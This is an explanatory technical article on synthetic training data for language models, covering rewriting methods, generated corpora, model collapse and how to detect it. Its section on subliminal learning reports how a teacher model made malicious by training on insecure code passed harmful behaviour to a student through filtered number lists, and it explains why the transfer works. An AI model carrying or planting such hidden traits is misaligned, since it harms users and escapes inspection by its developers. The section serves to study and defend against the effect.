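The BeyondWeb model reached RedPajama's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, a 7.7-fold speed-up. DatologyAI sells data curation, and its own product came first in this comparison. The speed-up also overstates the effect of rewriting, because BeyondWeb starts from pages that DatologyAI had already selected for quality, while the RedPajama text had little filtering.

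A smaller experiment is more informative about training runs limited by the supply of data. DatologyAI set a training budget of 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, limited the good web text to 10 billion tokens, and tried several ways to fill the rest of the budget.

| What filled the other 10 billion tokens | Average on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| The same text again | 45.5% |
| Different web text of the same quality | 46.2% |
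| A model's continuations of the text | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the text | 46.7% |
| Rewrites of the text | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb's rewrites | 50.4% |

Fresh text beat a second pass over the same text by only 0.7 points, which fits the finding that text keeps nearly all of its value on a second pass. The rewrites beat fresh text by 3 to 4 points, so they must supply something that web pages lack, beyond making up for a shortage of text.

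Rephrasing web text probably helps partly because it changes the format. Only about 2.7% of the web text that DatologyAI sampled was conversational, while most of the tests consist of questions. But adding more natural conversations from the web gave only modest gains that soon levelled off. Summaries helped without changing the format much, which suggests that having more information per token also matters.

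Rewriting low-quality pages also helped. When the second half of the budget was low-quality web text, the model scored 45.6%, and rewriting that text raised the score to 48.6%. Rewriting the good text again was still slightly better, at 49.2%. Rewriting could therefore enlarge the stock by recovering some of the 60% to 90% of web text that the filters behind Epoch's estimate discard.

The technique has spread quickly to the largest models. DatologyAI lists Qwen 2.5, Grok, GPT-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 among the models whose developers report substantial use of rephrasing or gains from it. This doesn't show how much of the improvement in those models came from rephrasing.

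### How much rewritten text to use

The broadest study of mixtures is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta, 2025). The researchers trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary Common Crawl text with three kinds of generated text: rewrites in clear, encyclopedic English, rewrites as questions and answers, and textbook chapters that a model wrote from keywords. They measured loss on unseen human text from various sources.

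Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbooks was clearly worse. Mixtures gave the best results. With one third rewritten text and two thirds web text, a model reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds textbooks never did.

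To find the best proportions, Kang and colleagues trained about 400 more models with shares of generated text from 0% to 100%. For encyclopedic rewrites, the best share was consistently about 30%. For question-and-answer rewrites, it fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. Textbooks were worth including only at shares below 5% in small runs, though the best share rose with scale. In these runs they tested no shares between 20% and 50%, so the 30% figure lies between two tested points, but it agrees with their separate runs at 33%.

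These experiments let every mixture draw on as much web text as it needed, so they show that rewriting speeds up learning even when more human text is available. The web text was also unfiltered, so a good filter would probably have achieved some of the same gain. The benefit shrank somewhat as models grew, and larger models tolerated a smaller share of generated text, so the 30% figure may not extend to a model a hundred times the size.

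Three studies found that using a very large model to rewrite web text wastes compute, but they differ on how small the model can be. Kang and colleagues got better results with Llama 3 rewriters of 8 billion parameters than of 3 billion, and no further gain at 70 billion. The largest model was worse for encyclopedic rewrites. DatologyAI found only marginal gains beyond 3 billion. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), who generated over a trillion tokens while building the FinePhrase dataset, saw no benefit beyond 1 billion. They also found that rewriting text as tables, maths problems, FAQs or tutorials worked better than earlier styles of rewriting.

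### SynPro: rewriting that follows the model

All of these methods keep the rewriting model fixed. Its output becomes less useful as training goes on because the student has already learned most of what it can from the rewrites. SynPro, proposed by Yu and Xiong, retrains the rewriting models whenever the student stops improving.

It uses two operations. Rephrasing keeps a document's structure and meaning but changes the wording and removes debris from web scraping. Reformatting turns the document into something else, such as a comparison, a list of key facts or a question with its answer. From a sentence about where and when the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, originated, it might produce a question about the method's origin and a short answer. The system then works in rounds:

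1. The student trains on the human text and the first set of rewrites until its loss on a reference set stops improving. The reference set is FLAN, a collection of language tasks.
2. Reinforcement learning updates the two rewriting models, using rewards that depend on the student's current state.
3. The updated models rewrite the whole human corpus again, and the new text joins the training set alongside everything already there.

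In practice this converged after three rounds. The reward for each rewrite has three parts:

reward = quality + faithfulness + 3 · influence

A small model scores quality by rating text on 13 criteria, such as coherence. The test for faithfulness depends on the operation. A rephrased document earns the reward only if it is close enough in meaning to the original, keeps its structure and is no more than 1.25 times as long. For a reformatted document, a classifier trained on 10,000 labelled examples decides whether the content is true to the source.

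Influence estimates how much the student would learn from the text:

influence = loss on the rewrite now − loss on the rewrite after a training step on the reference set

The aim is to find rewrites that improve the student on the reference set. Testing this directly would take a separate training step for every rewrite. For small steps, however, training on text A changes the loss on text B by an amount proportional to the dot product of their gradients. The dot product is the same in either order, so the developer can instead take a single training step on the reference set and measure the loss on each rewrite before and after.

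Yu and Xiong trained models with 0.4, 1.1 and 2 billion parameters. Most runs used a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. The comparison models trained either on repeated human text until they stopped improving, or on fresh human text with as many tokens as SynPro used in total.

| Parameters | Distinct human text (α) | Repetition | SynPro | All fresh text | SynPro's effective tokens, as a multiple of repetition's |
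|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 0.4 billion tokens (0.05) | 43.6% | 47.8% | 48.4% | 3.4 |
| 0.4 billion | 0.8 billion tokens (0.1) | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% | 5.2 |
| 0.4 billion | 1.2 billion tokens (0.15) | 47.3% | 51.8% | 51.3% | 8.6 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion tokens (0.1) | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 3.7 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion tokens (0.1) | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% | 3.4 |

The percentages are average accuracy on nine tests of common sense, language and basic science. With α at 0.1, SynPro produced 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repetition did. In the smallest of those runs, repeating 0.8 billion tokens was as effective as training on 6.6 billion fresh ones, and SynPro raised this to 34.1 billion.

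With α at 0.1, the full system closed 79% of the gap between repetition and fresh text for the smallest model. This share fell to 41% without rephrasing, 29% without reformatting, 52% without the influence reward, 39% without the faithfulness reward, 26% without the quality reward and 39% without any reinforcement learning. Before training, only 34.8% of the rewriting model's reformatted documents were true to the source, compared with 96.1% afterward.

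### How far to trust the multiple

SynPro's gains take more compute than repetition. Each method ran until it stopped improving, so the smallest model trained on 48 billion tokens with SynPro and 10.9 billion with repetition. Based on Yu and Xiong's figures, repetition would have taken about 37 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, and SynPro 221 hours in total. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, the totals were about 340 and 614 hours. The relative gap narrows as the model grows because the rewriting models stay small. The extra compute is a modest objection, since a developer limited by data has compute to spare by definition.

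The effective tokens are harder to interpret. In three of the five runs, SynPro beat the same number of fresh human tokens, so its text can't just be a substitute for missing web pages. The individual tests suggest this is because the student became especially good at answering short questions, which much of the reformatted text resembles and the FLAN reference set rewards. At 2 billion parameters, SynPro scored 47.3% on CommonsenseQA against 41.7% for fresh text, but 53.9% against 56.5% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Fine-tuning every model on FLAN afterwards reduced SynPro's lead over repetition only from 4.1 points to 3.7, so a better grasp of the format doesn't explain the whole lead.

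The gain is smaller under a stricter measure. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, an α of about 0.03. They tuned repetition carefully, set no limit on training and measured loss on ordinary unseen web pages. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each page as an encyclopedia article up to 32 times. Adding these rewrites lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as having 1.48 times as much web text. More rewrites seemed unlikely to help.

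Arranging the text differently gave larger gains. Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document, with the original at the end, worked as well as having 1.64 times as much text. Cutting the page into pieces and inserting a model-written explanation of how each piece leads to the next worked as well as having 1.80 times as much. With these long documents, the student could train for about five times as many steps before it began to overfit.

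The two sets of multiples aren't directly comparable. Kim and colleagues estimate how much more web text a developer would need to match the result if the text could also be repeated, while Yu and Xiong convert to text that a model sees once. For accuracy on the nine tests, SynPro's multiple would still be above 1.5 by Kim and colleagues' measure, because 0.8 billion tokens with SynPro beat 1.2 billion with repetition by three points. On unseen web text, though, SynPro lowered the 1.1-billion-parameter model's loss by only 0.08 compared with repetition, less than the 0.14 from plain rewriting in the other study. The models and corpora differ, but rewriting seems to improve question answering much more than it improves prediction of web text in general.

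The biggest gap in the evidence is scale. SynPro's largest run had 4 billion tokens of human text, and Motif 3's corpus is about 3,000 times as large. At α = 0.1 the multiple fell from 5.2 to 3.7 to 3.4 as the models grew, and its value for larger models is unknown. A small sample of the web states most facts once or not at all, so a second wording is valuable. In a corpus of 12 trillion tokens, common facts already appear on thousands of pages in different words, so rewriting them may add little. The tests were also easy. On MMLU, the 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% with SynPro and 30.5% with repetition, where guessing gives 25%.

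The rewriting model may also add knowledge of its own. SynPro's rewriter started from an existing model with about a billion parameters, which must have trained on far more than 0.8 billion tokens. When Yu and Xiong instead built the rewriter from the student's own repetition-trained checkpoint, it still closed 68% of the gap, so most of the gain remained. Kim and colleagues found that a student five times larger gained more from the same rewriter, which would be surprising if rewriting only copied a stronger model.

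### Corpora generated from scratch

Some projects have models write the whole corpus. Microsoft's phi models made the idea famous, and Hugging Face openly reproduced their synthetic-textbook recipe with Cosmopedia, a set of more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the open model Mixtral 8x7B. The generating model has to write from memory, so it must be large, and its mistakes go into the corpus. Later phi models again included selected web data. Plain summaries may work about as well with less compute. In DatologyAI's 20-billion-token experiment, training on summaries gave a score of 46.7%, compared with 47.1% for Cosmopedia.

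In *It's All Training*, the PleIAs researchers describe SYNTH, a corpus built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles so that the generator doesn't have to rely on its memory. SYNTH combines query synthesis and response synthesis. A query model reads a passage and writes a question about it. A reasoning model then gets the question, the passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection, and writes a reasoning trace and an answer. Both are small models that the researchers fine-tuned on examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

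Prompting one large model with rotating instructions produced a narrow range of questions. The query model instead receives random settings for each question, such as type, difficulty, language and the sort of person asking. One question in five is impossible, absurd or ambiguous, and the right response is to refuse, correct the question or hedge. Without such questions, the student would learn to answer every question confidently.

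Each passage yields about 100 examples, and the articles' 80 million tokens grow to almost 80 billion, or roughly a thousand generated tokens per original token. The megadocument experiment, with 32 rewrites per page, produces about 18 generated tokens per original token.

The 600-million-parameter SYNTH model learned to answer questions in a single training stage, while the two comparison models needed separate post-training before they could produce a valid multiple-choice answer. One of them had been trained for 17 passes over English Wikipedia, about 9 billion tokens.

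| Pretraining data | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, repeated | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDF documents | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| SYNTH without reasoning traces | 41.8% | 22.0% |
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |

Guessing scores about 25% on most of the multiple-choice tests, so the models trained on human text had hardly learned to take them, even after the extra training. The 16-point lead is therefore less impressive than it looks. The open-ended tests are a better comparison, and SYNTH still scored roughly twice as high as the others on them.

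The drop from removing reasoning traces came mostly from two tests, one of truthfulness and one of nuclear engineering, where scores fell by 9 and 10 points. Recall of facts hardly changed. These results come from only one run of each version, so the details may not repeat.

The SYNTH model trained on a small fraction of the tokens used for Qwen3-0.6B, an openly released model of similar size, and scored 4.7 points lower on multiple choice and 0.7 points lower on open-ended questions.

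### Facts that no source contains

SYNTH's weakness in broad web knowledge comes from its limited set of source articles. PleIAs researchers tested a larger SYNTH model, which activates about 1 billion of its 13 billion parameters per token, on 500 subjects from those articles and 600 other Wikipedia subjects. The model declined to answer about 20% of the time on the first group and 67% on the second. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable claims were right for the first group and 62% for the second. OLMoE, a web-trained model with a similar number of active parameters, declined only 7% of the time on the second group and was right 81% of the time. Training on a thousand generated tokens for each original one taught the SYNTH model its source articles thoroughly but very little about other subjects.

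A rewrite of a web page about a bridge can present the opening date in a sentence, a timeline or a quiz question, but it can't faithfully add the engineer's name if the page doesn't include it. If the name appears anyway, the rewriting model either reproduced it from its own training data or made it up.

This point has a general version in information theory. Under the data processing inequality, processing data can't increase the information it carries about something else. Models can still improve by training on rewrites of their own training data, though people sometimes conclude from the inequality that they can't. Kim and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models did improve this way. The inequality limits what the text contains, but a model that has seen a page once or twice has usually learned only part of it. Rewriting can help the model learn the rest, after which it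 can't learn anything more from further rewrites of that page.

Teaching a model new facts requires new source text, though sometimes only a little. To adapt their 600-million-parameter model to telecommunications, the PleIAs researchers added about 93 million tokens of technical standards and Wikipedia articles on the subject. Their pipeline turned these into about 460 million tokens of training data, and the model's score on a telecoms test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%.

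## How generated data can damage a model

The data processing inequality only sets an upper limit on how much information generated text can contain. In practice, a model's output usually contains less information than its training data. If a second model trains on that output, and a third on the second model's output, the losses add up, which is called model collapse.

### A copy of a copy

A bell curve is enough to show the effect. Take a normal distribution with a variance of 1, draw 100 numbers from it and fit a new normal distribution to them. Then draw 100 numbers from the fitted curve, fit again, and so on. The standard way to fit the variance is to average the squared distances from the sample's own mean. That mean sits slightly closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the result is a little too small on average:

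expected new variance = (99/100) · old variance

After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. A typical run ends near 13%, and the expected value is higher because the variance happens to grow in a few runs.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1. In a typical run, the variance still shrinks to about 36% of its original value after 100 rounds, because a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves only 99% of the starting value. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with this correction, the variance tends to zero with probability 1 if the sample size stays fixed. The mean is also typically off by about one original standard deviation after 100 rounds.

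Larger samples slow this considerably. With 10,000 numbers per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is still 99% of the original.

In text, rare statements correspond to the tails of the curve. Suppose a model mentions some fact in one of every 10,000 documents it writes. A set of 10,000 generated documents has a 37% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of leaving the fact out, and if it does, a new model trained only on that set cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little resemblance to the original data and usually much less variety.

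### The experiments in Nature

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then had it write the 64 tokens after every 64-token block of the training set. They fine-tuned the next model on this artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original, and repeated the process for up to nine generations.

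The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, the paper describes the loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which probably means a rise of 20 to 28 points, since the starting value was 34. Either way, the models were still much better than before fine-tuning. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the damage was minor.

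The models' output shows the decline more clearly. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant sentences about architecture. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repetition didn't help. The models avoided repeats by choosing worse continuations, which doubled perplexity.

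Shumailov and colleagues used a harsh set-up. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so drops unlikely text starting in the first round. They did not remove bad output, and the generated text replaced all or most of the human text. Few developers would do any of this on purpose, and the experiment repeated it nine times in a row.

### Adding generated data to human data

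Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, changed one part of this set-up. Each new model trained on the original data plus everything that earlier models had generated. Their mathematical case is linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship with d coefficients to T noisy examples per round. If E₁ is the error of the first model, trained on real data alone, the error after n rounds is

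replacing the data: E₁ · n

accumulating the data: E₁ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. Noise from round i is in only 1/i of the accumulated data, so it shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

| Training data for the last model | Error after 2 rounds | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
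| Latest generated set only | 2 E₁ | 10 E₁ | 100 E₁ |
| Generated data only, with the set growing each round | 1.5 E₁ | 2.9 E₁ | 5.2 E₁ |
| Real data plus all generated sets | 1.25 E₁ | 1.55 E₁ | 1.63 E₁ |
| The same amount of data, all of it real | about 0.5 E₁ | about 0.1 E₁ | about 0.01 E₁ |

The first entry matches an older result. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites a 2020 finding by Awan and Cai that an estimate made from data generated by a fitted model has twice the variance of one made from the real data.

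Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters. Test loss rose with each generation when new data replaced old, and stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. Their "real" data was itself model output, the TinyStories dataset written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but details like glasses disappeared.

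The result is less reassuring than it may sound, because in the regression the generated data never helps and the last model is always worse than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports a similar finding by Kazdan and colleagues, in which a model that accumulated too much synthetic data ended up worse than one trained only on real data.

### How a 1% share can hurt

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied what happens to a single model as its training set grows while a fixed share of it remains synthetic. They also used linear regression. When the number of examples n is large compared with the number of coefficients d, the test error is roughly

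σ² · d/n + p² · c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the generated answers differ on average from the real ones. More data shrinks the left-hand term but doesn't affect p²c², so the error levels off above zero unless p shrinks too. This is the basis for the paper's claim that as little as 1% synthetic data can lead to collapse.

A small share of bad data adds little error until the training set is enormous. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 1% share puts the floor at 0.0001, and noise adds more error than that until the set has 10,000 examples per coefficient. With a 30% share the floor is 0.09, and the error from noise falls to that level at about 11 examples per coefficient.

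In this analysis, giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the problem. As the data grows, the best weight for them approaches zero, which amounts to throwing them away.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on short stories, some of them written by another GPT-2 model. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra data. They expect the improvement to stop eventually, but they base this on the theory. In a separate test on synthetic stories alone, larger models had lower loss than smaller ones when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens, but higher loss when trained on more than about 30 billion.

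### What divides the two sides

The two theorems are compatible because their definitions of collapse differ. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a sequence of models collapses if its error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues say a model collapses if more data stops improving it. By the second definition, models trained on accumulated data also collapse. After ten rounds, their error is 1.55 E₁, about 15 times what it would be with the same amount of real data.

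They also make different assumptions about the mistakes in generated data. In the accumulation analysis, the first model makes mistakes only because its sample is limited, so the mistakes shrink as the real dataset grows. This better describes random mistakes, such as many arithmetic slips. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a mismatch that doesn't shrink as the training set grows, which better describes a teacher that has learned something false.

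Neither analysis includes a way for generated data to be better than the available human data, such as filtering, a stronger teacher, or rewriting that makes a page easier to learn from. Kang and colleagues found that models learned faster from mixtures of web pages and rewrites than from web text alone, and therefore argue that the theory shouldn't be extended to a single round of large-scale pretraining. But those gains came mostly from grounded rewriting, so they limit how widely the warning applies without refuting it.

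Some of the dispute over model collapse arises because researchers use the term differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings in the literature: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to a few types, output that becomes uniform, and artefacts that get stronger with each generation.

### Letting in outside information

Marsili and his collaborators showed that one outside data point prevents the collapse in a particular set of simple statistical models, according to the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) presents the work as a possible remedy for AI systems in general, but ICTP notes that the models differ from realistic neural networks.

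In the bell curve example, adding one number freshly drawn from the original distribution to the 100 generated numbers in each round's fit is enough to prevent total collapse. The expected variance then settles at about 66% of the original instead of falling towards zero, but that is still a large loss.

A verifier is another source of outside information. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each example, and the model retrains on the accepted ones. In the paper's regression setting, the verifier rejects any example too far from its own estimate of the right answer. This filtering reduces random error but pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate, and after many rounds the model converges to exactly that estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast the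 model converges but not the estimate it converges to.

For example, suppose the true slope of a line is 2 and the verifier's estimate is 2.1. Moving towards 2.1 improves a model that starts at 2.5 but worsens one that starts at 2.02. Yi and colleagues therefore predict that early gains will level off and may reverse unless the verifier is perfect. They also trained a model on only 500 images of handwritten digits and then on its own output for 40 rounds. The digits degenerated without a verifier, but with one they became about as clear as those from a model trained on all 60,000 images.

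A model's own confidence might also serve as a filter, though researchers use it in opposite ways. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the model filter its outputs by its own confidence scores, with no outside check. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) make training ignore the tokens the model is most confident about. They had found that a fine-tuned Llama model was much more confident about text it had written than about unseen text, so high confidence is a clue that a model wrote the text.

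Their loss, truncated cross-entropy, is the usual −log p for tokens to which the model gives a probability p up to a threshold, and zero above it. With a threshold of 0.9, a token with probability 0.95 adds nothing to the loss, while one with probability 0.4 counts in full.

The researchers tested the new loss function in six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote the whole previous dataset and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15%. Models trained with the new loss tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes the work as a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

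The method is sensitive to the threshold. In a version of the bell-curve example, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the collapse considerably, but 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit. The researchers fine-tuned small existing language models (the Llama model had about a billion parameters), so the method remains unproven for pretraining a large model from scratch.

### Narrower queries and narrower responses

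Collapse can affect either half of a training example, and the damage is different in each. The variety of a dataset, measured as entropy in bits, splits in the same way as the probability of a pair:

H(x, y) = H(x) + H(y | x)

A dataset with 1,024 equally common queries and 32 equally common responses to each has 10 + 5 = 15 bits of entropy. Cutting it to 128 queries leaves 12 bits, and so does keeping all the queries but only four responses to each. A single diversity score based on total entropy would therefore not distinguish a loss of query diversity from a loss of response diversity.

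**Queries.** Generated queries can cluster around a few subjects, as when question writers in self-play settle on templates. The student then isn't trained on other subjects, and its answers there may stay the same or get worse as a side effect of other training. Queries can narrow quickly if the model that generates them writes about popular subjects more often. If each round halves the share of questions about maritime law, five rounds cut it to a thirty-second of the original. Restoring the missing subjects takes new seeds or documents, not better responses.

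**Responses.** When generated responses are too alike, the student changes how it answers even the queries it sees most often. Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, strongly affects how similar the responses are. Sampling at temperature t means raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. If three ways of beginning an answer have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.3 changes these to about 91%, 9% and 0.2%. If a student learns those proportions and generates at the same temperature, the probability of the most common beginning rises to more than 99.9%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that when generated data replaced the original data, error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

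Choosing the best responses can have the same effect. Yi and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work in which repeatedly keeping the outputs that score highest under a reward raises the average reward to its maximum but eliminates variety in the outputs.

Responses also carry over the teacher's errors. If the teacher makes a different mistake each time, the student sees many conflicting wrong answers and learns little from any of them. If the teacher always gives the same wrong date for a treaty, every extra response to that query reinforces the error. This is the lasting mismatch c² in the analysis by Dohmatob and colleagues, and generating more data from the same teacher won't reduce it.

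### When the data comes from a different model

A teacher model can also be a poor match for a particular student even when its text contains no errors. In the experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues on text generated from empty prompts, Qwen2.5-0.5B gained most from its own output and least from a Llama model's. To check whether this was only because Qwen writes better training text, they repeated the test with Llama 3.2 1B as the student. It did no better with Qwen's text than with its own, and did worse on two of the tests on which its own text helped.

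After training on its own text, Llama improved modestly on multiple-choice comprehension tests, did not improve at maths, and became substantially worse at writing code. Qwen improved at reasoning, maths and code, but its gains on GSM8K peaked early in training and then faded. A developer who checked only Qwen's peak or only Llama's comprehension scores would have missed these declines.

Alemohammad and colleagues hypothesize that training on text from a related model moves the student's parameters in directions that suit what the student already knows. They did not measure those directions.

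### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In other cases the student learns something from its teacher that isn't visible in the data at all. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning, in a paper of that name. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They gave a model, GPT-4.1 nano, a standing instruction that it loves owls. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers.
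3. A program discarded every response that contained anything except a correctly formatted list of numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the instruction, on the remaining lists.

The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. The same happened with other animals and trees, and with teachers that wrote code or maths reasoning instead of numbers. A more serious trait also passed to the student when the number lists came from a teacher that had become malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, while the comparison models almost never did.

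The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the student start at parameters θ and the teacher at θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, let J be the matrix that records how each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by η · JᵀJδ, where η is the step size, and

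δ · (η · JᵀJδ) = η · ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about. If the student and teacher start from different models, δ no longer describes the gap between them, so this isn't guaranteed. The argument covers one small training step and doesn't prove that the trait will be strong after full training.

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced much of the transfer to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Leaving these tokens out of the loss mostly stopped the transfer, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts often did too. The effect is therefore fragile, and a normal pipeline with varied prompts may weaken it by accident.

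Developers cannot rule out a hidden trait just by reading or filtering the responses. Using a teacher from another model family greatly reduces the risk, but the results from Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that its text may be less useful. Testing the teacher for bad behaviour before it writes anything avoids this trade-off, at least for traits that the tests can detect.

### Warning signs

Average loss and accuracy are poor indicators of this damage. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that a model's predictions can keep getting less varied and covering fewer rare cases while the usual scores look stable or even improve. Four other measurements are more likely to reveal a problem.

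**Falling diversity scores.** *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists several measures of diversity, including the average similarity between texts, the entropy of short word sequences, and the number of distinct words divided by the total. That ratio falls as texts get longer, so only samples of equal length can be compared fairly. A developer should measure queries and responses separately and track both from one generation to the next, since there is no natural threshold for a good score.

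A program can detect repeated openings by counting how many responses begin with the same five words. If the ten most common openings account for 4% of human answers and 40% of generated ones, the generated answers are less varied, even if every one is correct. The same count reveals templates in queries.

**Lower accuracy on rare facts.** An overall score can easily hide a drop in accuracy on rare facts. If they make up 5% of a test and accuracy on them halves from 40% to 20%, the total falls by only one point. It's better to group questions by how often the fact appears in the human data and report the rarest group separately. The test built by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues suits this because its questions come from the training text. It generates five questions for each paragraph and checks whether the model gives a true continuation a higher probability than a false one.

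Alemohammad and colleagues found that after they trained Pythia models on the models' own output, the models could reproduce over 95% fewer passages word for word, while benchmark scores held steady or improved. They regard this as a benefit for privacy. It also shows that a model can lose much of its memorized text without its scores falling, though it may still know the facts in that text.

**Gains that shrink on new tests.** Benchmark questions can remain in generated data even after screening. Suppose training raises a model's score from 60% to 72% on a well-known test, but only from 58% to 61% on new questions of the same kind. Nine of the twelve points gained on the well-known test may then come from leaked questions. The new test has to be large, because a score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points.

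A developer who has no fresh test can check whether the gains depend on how closely the training text resembles the benchmark. Alemohammad and colleagues removed generated text that shared eight-word sequences with any test. They then split the rest by how close its meaning was to that of GSM8K problems and trained on each part separately. Both parts gave nearly the same improvement, which is good evidence that leaked questions didn't cause the gains.
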